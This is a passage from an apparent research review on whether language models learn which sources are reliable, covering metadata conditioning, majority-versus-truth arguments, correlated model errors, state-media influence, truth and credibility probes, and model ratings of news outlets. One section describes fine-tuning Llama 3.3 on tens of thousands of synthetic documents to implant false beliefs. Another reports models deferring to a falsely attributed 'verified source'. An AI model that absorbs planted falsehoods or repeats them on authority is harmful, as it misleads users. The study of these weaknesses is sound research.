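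The models had also learned something about particular sites. On a test of common-sense questions, the 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 54.7% with no web address in front of the question. It scored 53.6% with the address of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive content, and 60.9% with that of Fact Monster, a trivia site. The model may have learned that Fact Monster is more reliable, or the address may have helped because the site's pages resemble quiz questions. Addresses that Gao and colleagues made up, such as factquizmaster.com, also raised scores on average. These sites had no track record to learn from, so the words in their addresses must have acted as a cue about credibility or format.

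The researchers also replaced each site's name with a random string during training, and the average score stayed at 56.7%, so the improvement didn't depend on what the names meant. The model could still have learned how good each site was, because a model can learn which random strings mark reliable text, as it did with Krasheninnikov's tags. But short topic labels, written by another model that had read the documents, worked almost as well as site names (56.6%). The model may have given more weight to useful groups of documents, or it may only have organised its text better, without knowing which groups were good. Gao and colleagues suggest both explanations, and their results fit either.

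Later studies confirm that web addresses help but have not settled why. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with full addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion without them. Labels for a document's quality or topic gave no such benefit. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond URLs* that sufficiently precise quality scores speed up training about as much as addresses do. Scores rounded to 3, 4 or 5 did not help, but scores with an extra digit did.

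That might suggest that addresses help by indicating how good a page is, and models trained with addresses did carry more information about the quality score in their internal activations. But the score is a language model's judgement of how educational a page is, and a page can be educational in style and wrong. The site's name alone also gave only about half the benefit of the full address, and the rest of an address often summarises the page's topic, which has nothing to do with the source's record. Fan and colleagues say they still lack a clear understanding of why such labels help. They also cite *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), a study with artificial grammars, as evidence that the benefit depends on the length of the prompt and the setting.

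*MAPLE* (2026) reports a modest but consistent benefit from keeping information about where each news article came from, and suggests that the web address accounts for most of it. The study uses questions whose correct answer depends on the place, so the address can help a model choose between answers that are each right somewhere. This is a different task from telling a true report from a false one.

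### From random tags to real sources

The chatbot and alias experiments are fairly good evidence that ordinary training can teach a model which of two sources to follow. In both, a source counts as "right" if it agrees with the rest of the training data, which may itself be false. The good and bad sources also supplied equal amounts of text, so the experiments don't show whether a model would still follow the better source if the worse one supplied ten times as much.

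Real sources are also much harder to identify than random tags. A tag always had the same form and, in the main experiment, came before the claim. The newsletter's name might be at the top of the page, abbreviated, or missing from copies of the text. *The SMeL Test* (2025), which introduces a test of media literacy for language models, argues that models train on text without metadata and so have to tell sources apart mainly by "superficial stylistic cues". This is a little too strong, because many pages include their own name or the names of the sources they quote. But a model that relied on style would judge any text that reads like a newsletter by this one newsletter's record.

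The artificial data also made it unusually easy to learn which source was right. In the chatbot experiment, an unattributed description showed which source was right in two thirds of the disagreements. In the alias experiment, the first stage had five questions and answers for each alias, and the model went through the data 20 times. By contrast, most of the newsletter's claims appear nowhere else, so a model has little to check them against. Neither experiment included a source that was reliable on one subject and unreliable on another.

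Larger datasets could strengthen or weaken the result. Berglund and colleagues point out that more data may make it harder for a model to connect related documents, but may also give it richer knowledge for connecting them. Newer models have some of the same ability. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on descriptions of three invented chatbots and then showed it examples of their replies. It could name the chatbot that replied in German, but struggled with the other two. The study did not vary the reliability of sources.

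The most realistic test so far found little sign that a source's standing matters. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3, released in 2024, to accept false claims, such as that 450°F is the usual temperature for baking a cake. For each claim they generated 40,000 documents, including news articles and academic papers. One version of the documents featured well-known, credible people and institutions, another featured invented ones, and a third had none. The model accepted the claims about equally with all three. Replacing technical language with everyday wording made the documents somewhat less effective on some tests, but it also made them more generic, so the cause is unclear. Whether the documents were consistent with one another and stated the claim directly mattered more.

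If pretraining had taught Llama to absorb much more from respected institutions, their names should have helped. However, Slocum and colleagues found that a model usually starts to accept a claim after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, so 40,000 documents on the same side may have been too many for the source to make much difference. A better test would use far fewer documents, half from well-known institutions and half from obscure ones that contradict them.

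## Do models learn accuracy, or agreement with the majority of the text?

In the experiments with chatbots and aliases, the researchers wrote the rest of the training text to agree with the better source. On the real web, the most common answer to a question is sometimes wrong. A source that gives the right answer then disagrees with most of the training text on that question, and pretraining includes no separate list of true statements to show which answer is correct.

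According to *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025), pretraining raises the probability of the sentences in the training text, whatever their content. If so, keeping track of a source helps a model only when the source's statements help predict other text. A model can therefore learn to rely on a source because the source agrees with other text, whether or not that text is true.

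### An accurate source and one that copies the majority

Suppose a corpus discusses 100 yes-or-no questions, and the majority of its text gives the right answer on 70 of them. Source A is right about all 100, so it agrees with the majority on 70. Source B copies the majority, so it agrees on all 100 and is right on 70. A model that judged the two sources by their agreement with the rest of the corpus would rate B above A.

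We can also calculate how much each source helps with prediction. Suppose that on every question, 80% of the passages give the majority's answer. B's answer then matches a randomly chosen passage 80% of the time, while A's matches it only 62% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). If "yes" and "no" are equally common overall, a model with no information about a question has an average loss of 1 bit when predicting a passage's answer. Using B's answer cuts the loss to 0.72 bits, while using A's cuts it only to 0.96, and using both is no better than using B's alone.

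Agreement is sometimes a good guide to accuracy. A source whose mistakes are unrelated to the majority's would agree with the majority on about 66 of the 100 questions if it were right 90% of the time, and on about 54 if it were right 60% of the time. A model that went by agreement would therefore rank such sources correctly. But even a perfect source would agree on only 70, so any source that agrees more often must share some of the majority's mistakes. Dong and colleagues' method of scoring websites by their facts had the same weakness, since it counted copied mistakes as independent votes.

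An accurate source can also disagree with the majority because the facts have changed. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* gives the example of Britain's prime minister, who is listed as Boris Johnson in text from 2020 and Rishi Sunak in text from late 2022. The first accurate reports of a new prime minister contradict years of earlier text.

### Newspapers, novels and spelling mistakes

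Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, looked for signs that models judge text by how well it agrees with other text. They invented 1,000 people and gave each one two conflicting sets of facts, covering birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject and employer. One set appeared in five biographies written in one style, such as a newspaper's, and the other set in five biographies written in another style, such as a novel's. The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on all the biographies. They then put both versions of each fact into short, plain sentences and checked which version the model gave the higher probability.

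Their preference score is the percentage of comparisons that the first style won, so 50 means no preference.

| Styles compared | Preference score for the first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9 |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7 |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8 |
| Scientific report and social media | 59.1 |
| Good spelling and poor spelling | 59.5 |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3 |
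| Social media and novel | 50.2 |

The model clearly responded to these credibility cues, though not very strongly, and the effect varied a lot by type of fact. The newspaper version beat the novel version on 80% of birth dates but only 55% of employers, and good spelling gave no advantage on degree subjects. Newspapers still scored 64.8 against novels when the test sentences imitated a novel, so the preference didn't arise because the test sentences resembled newspaper prose. Two Chinese-language models also preferred newspapers to social media, and larger Pythia models had a stronger preference than smaller ones.

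Li and colleagues propose that a model learns which features of a text go with statements that other texts support. To test this on sources without a history, they invented two groups of newspapers and began biographies with "According to" and a newspaper's name. For some people, the training data also included about ten biographies with no source, and the researchers varied how many of these agreed with each group, from 5:5 to 9:1. For the other people, the data included only two conflicting biographies, one from each group.

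When the two groups had equal support, the score on these remaining people was close to 50. As support for one group increased, the model increasingly favoured that group, even on people about whom it had no other evidence. A similar preference appeared when every biography cited the same invented newspaper, *Global News*, and only the volume number (below or above 1,000) distinguished the better-supported group from the other. The preference developed gradually and levelled off after about ten passes through the data.

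This experiment resembles Berglund and colleagues' experiment with two technology and business outlets, but what the model was learning is easier to see here. The people did not exist, so neither group of newspapers could be right about them. The groups differed only in how much other text agreed with each one.

The researchers also removed the preference for newspapers over novels by adding unsourced biographies that backed the two styles equally, which brought the score to about 50. When the added biographies backed the novels 9:1, the preference reversed.

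These are fine-tuning experiments on artificial text, and Li and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat them in pretraining. The experiments show that agreement with other text can create or remove a preference for a source. It's less certain that agreement created the original preference for newspapers. The model also learned faster from newspapers and scientific reports when nothing contradicted them, so formal prose may be easier to learn facts from. But that alone would not easily explain why the preference disappeared when support was equal.

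### Correct and incorrect mathematics

Truth might still have an advantage that experiments with invented people can't reveal. In mathematics, for example, a few rules produce all the correct answers, while mistakes can take any form. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, algebra and calculus. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with an incorrect one. In one corpus the errors were random. In another, the incorrect solutions to each type of problem all followed the same false rule.

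The usual way to test such a model is to compare the probability it gives the correct solution with the probability it gives one incorrect solution. Krestnikov shows why this is misleading. Suppose a model has learned that half of all solutions are correct and that an error can take any of 12 forms, but has no preference for correct solutions. It gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each incorrect one about 4%. The correct solution is more probable in every comparison, but only because the other 50% is split among 12 incorrect solutions.

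The latest version of the study therefore counts all the possible errors together:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(error) over all possible errors)

A model that merely reproduces the frequencies in its training text scores 50%, however many forms the errors can take. The largest model in the main experiment had 86 million parameters. On the usual test it preferred the correct solution in 87.4% of pairs, but its share was only 59.0%. There was a real preference for correct answers over random errors, but a much smaller one than the usual test suggested. (Li and colleagues' scores don't have this problem, because each of their facts had only one rival version.)

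Krestnikov found no preference for the truth over the consistent false rule. The correct solutions' share was between 43.5% and 48.8% across four model sizes. The false rule's solutions were slightly shorter on average, and shorter text tends to get a higher probability, so these figures don't mean that the models preferred the false rule. Among solutions of equal length, the correct solutions' share was between 46.7% and 49.3%.

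The models in the main experiment were tiny, and those below 86 million parameters showed no preference even against random errors, partly because very small models assign probability to solutions that appear nowhere in the text. Larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, showed the same contrast as the 86-million-parameter model, with shares of 54.5% to 56.8% against random errors and 49.3% to 50.7% against a consistent rule. Even these models are far smaller than commercial ones.

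When the errors were consistent, their frequency strongly affected which solution the model preferred. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it preferred it in 90%. Frequency had much less effect when the errors were random. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model that reproduced frequencies would have given correct solutions a 20% share, but the 86-million-parameter model gave them 36%.

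The result on consistent rules had one exception. When a false rule changed only the first multiplication in a problem and left the rest of the working correct, the model favored the correct solutions, with a share of 55.6%. Krestnikov has no explanation for this, so it remains unclear which consistent false rules will lead a model to favor correct solutions over them.

The word "compression" in the title comes from an explanation that Krestnikov has since withdrawn. According to that explanation, training favours whichever set of answers a model can describe most briefly. Correct answers follow from a few short rules, while a model has to memorise random errors one by one. The main evidence in the first version of the study came from replacing one false rule with two, one of which was picked at random for each problem. The correct solution then won 79% of pairs instead of 47%. But its share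 of the probability hardly changed, at 47.8% and 47.9%, so the apparent improvement came from splitting the errors into two forms. In another experiment, Krestnikov lengthened the false rule from one stored constant to as many as 64. If brevity mattered, the correct solution's share should have risen, but it fell slightly, from 55.6% to 51.3%.

Krestnikov found better evidence that what matters is whether a model can predict the errors. When a single digit in the problem determined which error appeared, the correct share fell to 43–45% in the larger models. This result is hard to interpret because the correct solution was still more probable than the particular error in the text, and the lower share may only mean that the models were less confident about the correct answer.

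### Does truth have an advantage because it fits together?

The results on random errors support an optimistic reply to the agreement argument. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so people who make mistakes independently should rarely give the same wrong answer. If four pages out of ten give a building's correct height and the other six each give a different wrong height, the correct height is still the most common.

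Truthful statements may also appear together. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2024) propose that models learn to represent "personas", groups of writers with similar habits, some truthful and some not. An author who says that the moon landing was a hoax is also more likely to say that the Earth is flat. A model that infers what kind of author wrote a page can better predict the rest of it. It might then treat a claim it has never seen as true because the author resembles others who tell the truth.

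If source A writes like other accurate sources, it could benefit from their record, even on the 30 questions where it contradicts the majority.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, calculated how much a model could gain from this. In their artificial text, each document makes two statements. With probability ρ both are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that has memorised the correct answers can look at the first statement and tell whether to expect a correct answer in the second. If there are very many possible answers, this reduces its loss on the second answer by:

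H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

The gain is a full bit when half the documents are truthful, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are. Small models trained on such text learned to do it even at 99%. They first memorised the correct answers, and only much later became less confident in them after a false statement.

A real model behaves similarly. Ravfogel and colleagues had the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 complete a sentence about which language somebody speaks. The probability of the correct answer was about 4.6 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones.

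The evidence that false statements cluster in real text is weaker. In 2,913 news articles, annotators had labelled about 2.1% of the events as certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false 0.09% of the time, about twice the 0.044% expected by chance. But such labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. An accurate report that a strike did not take place would count as a "false" event, so the figures may reflect how often articles report that something didn't happen more than how often they are wrong.

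A deeper problem with using these results to answer the agreement argument is that the model needs some statements to start from. The persona hypothesis explains only how it could spread trust from those statements to others. In Ravfogel and colleagues' artificial text, the "true" answer is by definition the one that appears most often, and the false answers are random. They describe the notion of truth found in real models similarly, as consistency with the majority of examples in the training data. Source B would do very well by that standard. The model could treat writers who repeat the same popular mistakes as a truthful persona and the writers who correct them as an untruthful one.

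Joshi and colleagues' version of the hypothesis also assumes that truthful and untruthful writers tend to use different words. If so, a model can recognise a persona from its style. This is useful when careful writers have a distinctive style, but careless writers can imitate that style, and it doesn't help the model recognise an accurate writer whose style is unusual. Ravfogel and colleagues show that a model doesn't strictly need such clues, since their artificial text had none.

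### When sources make the same mistake

Real mistakes often have a common cause, such as a misleading intuition, an influential book or a press release that many sites copied. Flat-Earth believers, for example, mostly make the same false claim about the Earth's shape. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that they used random errors for simplicity and that real false claims follow patterns.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) offers a simple model of when agreement is informative. Suppose that M judges answer a question, and that each judge who gets it wrong picks the same tempting answer with probability s. The chance that all M judges agree on that answer is the chance that they are all wrong, multiplied by s^M. If five judges are all wrong and s is 0.3, they will all give the tempting answer only about 0.2% of the time. If s is 0.9, they will do so 59% of the time, and nobody could tell from their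 agreement that they were wrong. The same reasoning applies to web pages.

Nobody has measured s for the web as a whole, but several studies have compared the mistakes of different language models. Their results are indirect evidence about the text, because the models learn from overlapping collections of it. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, while random picks would have matched 33% of the time. For 349 models answering questions that mostly had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after the researchers accounted for models from the same company or with the same design.

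Newer work shows the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested three leading models from different companies as judges of other models' answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

A test of language models on Colombian law closely resembles the example of sources A and B. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Scoring the models by their agreement with the majority would therefore have penalized the best one for some of its correct answers.

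Shared errors among models count against the idea that mistakes usually differ from one another, but they don't prove that the same errors are common in the training text. Models can also choose the same wrong option in a multiple-choice test because the question's phrasing makes it tempting, and they can pick up mistakes from one another's output.

Sometimes an organisation makes sources agree on purpose. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* that governments already influence models by controlling the media that supply training text. Models gave more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less media freedom, although the researchers note that this is only a correlation. They also found that commercial models answered questions about China's institutions and leaders more positively in Chinese than in English.

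State media can supply a large part of a model's training text in a less common language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) collected 118 million articles from state media and found that they account for up to 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. That is well short of a majority, but most web pages don't mention a given political event. Among those that do, the state's version could easily be the most common.

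The majority view can also differ between languages. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) asked three models about the war in Ukraine and found that the balance of their answers changed with the language of the question. The differences resembled political divisions in public opinion and in United Nations votes. We would expect this if models absorbed the prevailing view in each language, but the study did not trace the answers to training text. Many of the differences may also concern political judgements, which have no agreed correct answer.

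A false claim that conflicts with a lot of other text is harder to teach a model. In the fine-tuning experiments by Slocum and colleagues, models accepted most of the plausible false claims and used them in related tasks, even when told to reason from first principles. Claims that contradicted basic science or history were much less stable. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the false law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The probability a model assigned to a false claim before fine-tuning predicted fairly well how firmly it would accept the claim afterwards.

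When Slocum and colleagues had a reasoning model think for longer about six of the false claims, its answers rarely changed. In one case its reasoning mentioned that people commonly bake cakes at 350°F, but its final answer was still the 450°F it had learned in fine-tuning.

True statements tend to agree with each other, which helps a model learn some facts more than others. A false law of gravity would conflict with many descriptions of orbits, tides and falling objects, but a false report that a council rejected a block of flats conflicts with very little other text. If several websites copy that report, the training data may contain more text that repeats the mistake than text that agrees with a newsletter that reported the decision correctly.

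## What have researchers found about sources inside models?

The experiments so far judged models by their output. A model that favors the more reliable source might store an estimate of that source's accuracy, or it might only have learned the source's claims more strongly. Both would produce much the same output, so some researchers have examined the numbers a model computes as it reads.

### How a probe works

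A language model processes text in a series of layers, often a few dozen. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every piece of the text. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read one property from these numbers, such as whether the text came from a reliable source. If h is the list of activations, the probe calculates:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w contains one weight per activation, and b is a constant. Researchers choose w and b to fit a set of labelled examples, then test the probe on examples it hasn't seen. We can picture w as a direction in the space of possible activations, with p depending on how far along it a text's activations lie. Researchers can find a direction more quickly by averaging the activations for each of two groups of texts and subtracting one average from the other.

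Yeo, Churina and Jaidka (2026), in *Do You Trust Me?*, applied this method to 1,400 people's accounts of things they had bought, which readers had rated for trustworthiness. They used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Models of this size have about a thousand small components called attention heads, and the researchers trained a separate probe on each head. They trained each probe on 80% of the accounts and used it to predict the ratings of the rest. The best probe for each model was right 62% to 67% of the time.

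That is weak evidence. If the two groups were equal in size, the best of a thousand independent but useless probes would classify about 60% of the 280 test accounts correctly by luck. Also, the ratings record whether readers trusted an author, which may have little to do with whether the author was right.

Even a very accurate probe may have learned something other than reliability. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, trained a probe to separate four reputable news outlets from four disreputable ones, and it scored 100% at every layer, including the first. When they gave the outlets random labels instead, probes still learned them with 64% accuracy, which suggests that a probe can do well partly by memorising names.

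A probe that has learned to detect the intended property shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes. They can add the probe's direction to the activations, which they call steering, or remove it.

Many of these studies report the AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An AUROC near 0 means that the probe separates the groups but gives the negative examples the higher scores.

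### Traces of a source's record

Li and colleagues studied a model that had learned to favour one group of invented newspapers because other text agreed with them. They picked two newspapers from each group, averaged the model's activations over the biographies citing each one, and plotted the averages in two dimensions. Newspapers from the same group appeared close together. In another model, trained on the same biographies but with the newspaper's name at the end, the two groups were mixed, so the names alone don't explain the clusters.

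Word order probably matters because these models read from left to right, so a name can only help a model predict the facts that come after it. But this evidence is only a plot of four names, and a "record" here means agreement with other text.

In their experiment with good and bad tags, Krasheninnikov and colleagues used one probe to identify an alias's tag and another to detect whether the training text had defined the alias at all. Both probes failed when each definition began with the tag but succeeded when the alias came before the tag.

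The model made more use of good-tag definitions in either case, so this preference doesn't depend on a label that a linear probe can read. A model might absorb more from a reliable newsletter and keep no accessible record of which facts came from it. (A failed linear probe is only some evidence that information is missing, since the model could store it in a more complicated form.)

### Which document will the model answer from?

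In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave small models a question and two documents with incompatible answers, one true and one false. For example, one document dated the first Pokémon game to 1996 and the other to 1989. The prompt asked the model to describe any conflict, but it just answered 1989.

Researchers took the average activations when the model answered from the second document and subtracted the average when it answered from the first. In a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters, the resulting direction identified which document the model answered from on new questions, with an AUROC of 0.994.

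Since the true document normally came first, the direction could have marked position or truth instead, so Assefa and Cho also swapped the documents' order. The direction followed the document that the model answered from, whether or not it was true, with an AUROC of 0.993 in the original order and 0.997 in the swapped order. A related signal in individual neurons was weaker when the documents agreed or when there was only one, even on questions that the model couldn't answer from memory.

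Steering also changed which document the model answered from. Without steering, it answered from the second document 51.5% of the time. This rose to 74.7% when the researchers added the direction and fell to 32.2% when they subtracted it, while a random direction made almost no difference. In the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the AUROC was 0.980, but steering changed only 28 of 960 answers, compared with 2 for a random direction.

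The signal was strongest while the model was writing its answer and much weaker beforehand, so it is better evidence of which document the model chose than of why. The model could have chosen a document because of its wording, its position or how well it matched what the model had already learned.

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, studied one possible reason, an endorsement. They added a wrong answer to trivia questions and attributed it either to a "verified source" or to a user who claimed to be an expert. For each attribution they found a direction v by comparing activations with and without the endorsement, then removed it:

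h′ = h − (h·v)v

In a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, removing the source direction reduced agreement with the wrong source by 70 percentage points and agreement with the wrong user by 17. Removing the user direction reduced agreement with the wrong source by 11 points and agreement with the wrong user by 42. Two other models also showed different effects for sources and users, but in a fourth the researchers could not separate the source's effect from that of the model's general assistant persona.

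These models seem to handle a source's word partly separately from a user's. But the experiment compared an endorsement with no endorsement, and the "verified source" had no track record or audience. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) also reports that directions for authority transfer only weakly from one task to another.

### Directions for truth

A model that could recognise false statements could judge a source it knew nothing about. In *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues credit Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark with showing in 2024 that several families of models separate true statements from false ones along a direction, and that the same direction also works for other kinds of fact. "2 + 2 = 4" would lie on one side and "The capital of France is Rome" on the other.

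Such a direction could arise because true statements tend to appear together, as they do in the artificial text that Ravfogel and colleagues used. The researchers also worked out how a one-layer model distinguishes true statements from false ones.

When the model reads "The capital of France is Rome", it retrieves its memorised answer, Paris. It adds a signal for Paris and subtracts one for Rome, the answer in the text. It also subtracts a signal for France and adds one for Italy, the country whose capital is Rome. These four signals would cancel if the text said Paris, but they remain when it says Rome. If each has a strength of 1, their combined length is √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2.

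The model then rescales its activations to a fixed length, as most language models do. After a false statement, the leftover signals take up some of this length, which weakens the signal for the next answer and makes the model less confident in it. A linear probe can separate true from false statements after this rescaling but not before. The model memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches, but a probe could separate true from false statements only after about 7,500.

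This means the model keeps judging the page as it reads, which is close to estimating the source's reliability and doesn't require the source's name. But "true" here still means the most common answer, so a page that corrected a popular mistake would leave the same signals as a page that was wrong.

Ravfogel and colleagues do not claim that real models work exactly this way. In Llama 3, a probe separated true and false sentences about the languages people speak with over 95% accuracy in the middle and later layers. Adding the truth direction tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after several false sentences.

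### Do these probes work on new tasks?

If models had one general direction for truth, a probe trained on one kind of question should work on others. Armstrong and colleagues calculated directions for correct answers to general science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often invite popular misconceptions. In two small models, any two of these directions had a cosine similarity between −0.15 and 0.15, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The directions were somewhat more similar in a third model.

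The science direction helped models choose answers in similar school subjects but not on TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions. This is discouraging for using such a direction to find accurate sources that contradict the majority, because those sources matter most when a misconception is popular.

Adding the word "not" to a statement can make a probe misjudge whether it is true. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple facts were almost perfect from the fourth layer onwards. On negated versions of those facts, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, so they labelled true statements as false and false ones as true. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

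*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Its probes transferred well between most types of truth, including empirical, logical and ethical truth, but failed on some kinds of lying, such as lies that flatter a user's views. A probe trained on all the types together did well on each. Models may therefore have both general and specialised truth directions, and a probe trained on a narrow task may find a specialised one.

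A probe can also track something that merely accompanies correctness. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe to recognise when a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's first answer was correct, then asked the model the same questions again. The probe's score rose when the model switched to the correct answer, but it also rose on 79 of 80 questions where the model repeated a wrong one. The probe seemed to track whether the model was sticking to its answer. The pattern did not hold up on new questions for four other models, so it may be specific to the Qwen model.

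The most relevant evidence on sources comes from *Trust, but Don't Verify* by Pradhan and Goley (2026). They gave two 32-billion-parameter models a workplace discussion in which four sources disagreed about a number. One source might describe a sensible method but report an impossible result, such as a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400. A correct interval would be more than 50 times as wide.

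A probe for whether the method sounded appropriate transferred well between venture capital, marketing and public health, with AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.92 in the two models. A probe for whether the statistics were possible scored 0.52 and 0.56, close to chance. When the models saw the source's claim by itself, the statistics probe separated possible from impossible results fairly well (0.87 and 0.88, though these figures also count reversed separation as success). The models could represent the error, but when they had several sources to combine, a linear probe could no longer detect it, though one could still detect whether the method sounded appropriate.

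### Would a probe find reliability or fame?

None of these studies separates a source's reliability from its prominence. Liao and Cao come closest, using models that read images as well as text. They made screenshots of news articles, changed only the name at the top, and asked the models whether this was a credible news source. In their main model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, the odds were about 550 to 1 in favour of "yes" for *The New York Times* and about 100 to 1 in favour of "no" for the *National Enquirer*. The ranking of the eight outlets correlated at 0.88 with ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check.

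To avoid the problem of memorised names, the researchers trained a probe to predict the strength of the model's answer and tested it on an outlet missing from its training data. The probe worked best at layer 19 of 28. They also copied activations from a *Daily Mail* screenshot into the model as it read a *National Enquirer* one. Copying them had almost no effect in the early layers, but from layer 19 it made the *Enquirer* look more credible to the model. Steering the model along one direction at layer 20 cut the gap between the reputable and disreputable outlets by 41%. The same direction also affected seven other outlets, at 61% of its original strength.

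The *National Enquirer* is famous too, so a direction that tracked only fame would not have put it last. The model has apparently learned something about these outlets' reputations. It could have learned this from what other people write about them, without learning how often each outlet is right. It also rated the *Daily Mail* as fairly credible and put it above the *Daily Mirror*, which has a better rating. All eight outlets are well known, so the study doesn't show how the model would rate an accurate newsletter with a few hundred readers.

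A proper test would need accurate and inaccurate sources of every size. Researchers should judge accuracy by checking each source's claims on a given subject, because a rating of a whole outlet may partly reflect its fame. They would also have to count how often each source's name appears in the training text, which is possible only for models whose training data is public. No known study meets all these conditions.

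Suppose we train a probe to separate large, accurate sources from small, inaccurate ones. It could score an AUROC of 1 on new sources of the same two kinds whether it detects reliability or prominence. If we then test it on small, accurate sources and large, inaccurate ones, a probe that detects reliability will still score 1, but one that detects prominence will score 0 because it ranks every inaccurate source above every accurate one.

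The researchers would then have to intervene, ideally with separate directions for reliability and prominence, much as Kumar and Chopra did for sources and users. Removing the reliability direction while a model reads two contradictory documents should weaken its preference for the more accurate source. Removing the prominence direction should weaken its preference for the better-known source, and removing a random direction should weaken neither preference.

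Invented sources would make this easier. Researchers could repeat the experiment with random tags, but give the less accurate source ten times as many documents as the other in one version, and the more accurate source ten times as many in another. No other text would mention either source, so the model could not rely on reputation.

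## Can models judge how accurate a source is, and do they act on it?

Researchers can ask a model how it assesses a source instead of training a probe to find out. Several studies have asked models to rate news outlets and compared their ratings with experts'. Others have tested whether models rely less on the sources they rate badly.

### Asking models to rate news outlets

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, gave models only the web address of a news site and asked them to rate its credibility from 0 to 1, or answer −1 if they had no knowledge of it. The latest version of the study covers 7,523 sites and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta that were current in 2024. The researchers compared the models' ratings with scores that combine six sets of expert ratings, including those of NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC).

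On the 3,077 sites that all nine models rated, the models' ratings correlated at 0.50 on average with the experts' scores, ranging from 0.45 to 0.55 across models. At a correlation of 0.50, a model and the experts would agree about two times in three on which of two random sites is better.

Every model gave fewer ratings for less popular sites. Within each company's range, larger models declined to rate sites more often than smaller ones. This seems to be a point in their favour, because the smaller models made more mistakes. Yang and Menczer checked 200 sites by hand and found that some models rated sites they had failed to identify. Five of the nine models confused the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, aldf.com, with that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund.

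Among the sites that models did rate, the models' agreement with experts showed no clear link to a site's popularity. This result leaves out the sites they declined to rate, so it doesn't show that models judge obscure outlets well. A little-known site that a model can rate is probably one that other people have written about. The list also contained only expert-rated sites that were among the world's 5.5 million most popular, so it may have had few sources as small as our newsletter.

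In *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion, reporting that models performed better on more popular and American outlets. They used older models and MBFC's labels for factual reporting (low, mixed or high). When they asked GPT-3.5 directly for an outlet's label, it was right 51% of the time, while always answering "high" would have been right 57% of the time. They then asked it 18 narrower questions about each outlet, such as its stance on climate change. A simple classifier trained on the answers was right 81% of the time. These answers evidently contained more information about an outlet than GPT-3.5's direct rating did, although the classifier also had MBFC's labels to learn from.

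An audit of outlets in Bangladesh can't settle the disagreement, because it covers only the country's 20 most popular ones. In *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, Prama and Islam (2025) compared nine models with 32 people from journalism and media studies. The average correlation was 0.45, close to Yang and Menczer's figure, but with so few outlets the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.74. Models clearly lack ratings for many small outlets, but it's still unclear whether their ratings get worse for the small outlets they recognise.

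Both audits also found political bias. Yang and Menczer had data on the political leanings of 2,683 sites' audiences. Relative to the experts' ratings, seven of the nine models rated left-leaning sites more generously than right-leaning ones. When the researchers told the models to answer as a Republican, all nine favoured right-leaning sites. In Bangladesh, six of the nine models favoured outlets that they associated with the Awami League, which governed the country until 2024. This result is weaker because it depends on the models' own party labels, and the human raters considered 19 of the 20 outlets independent.

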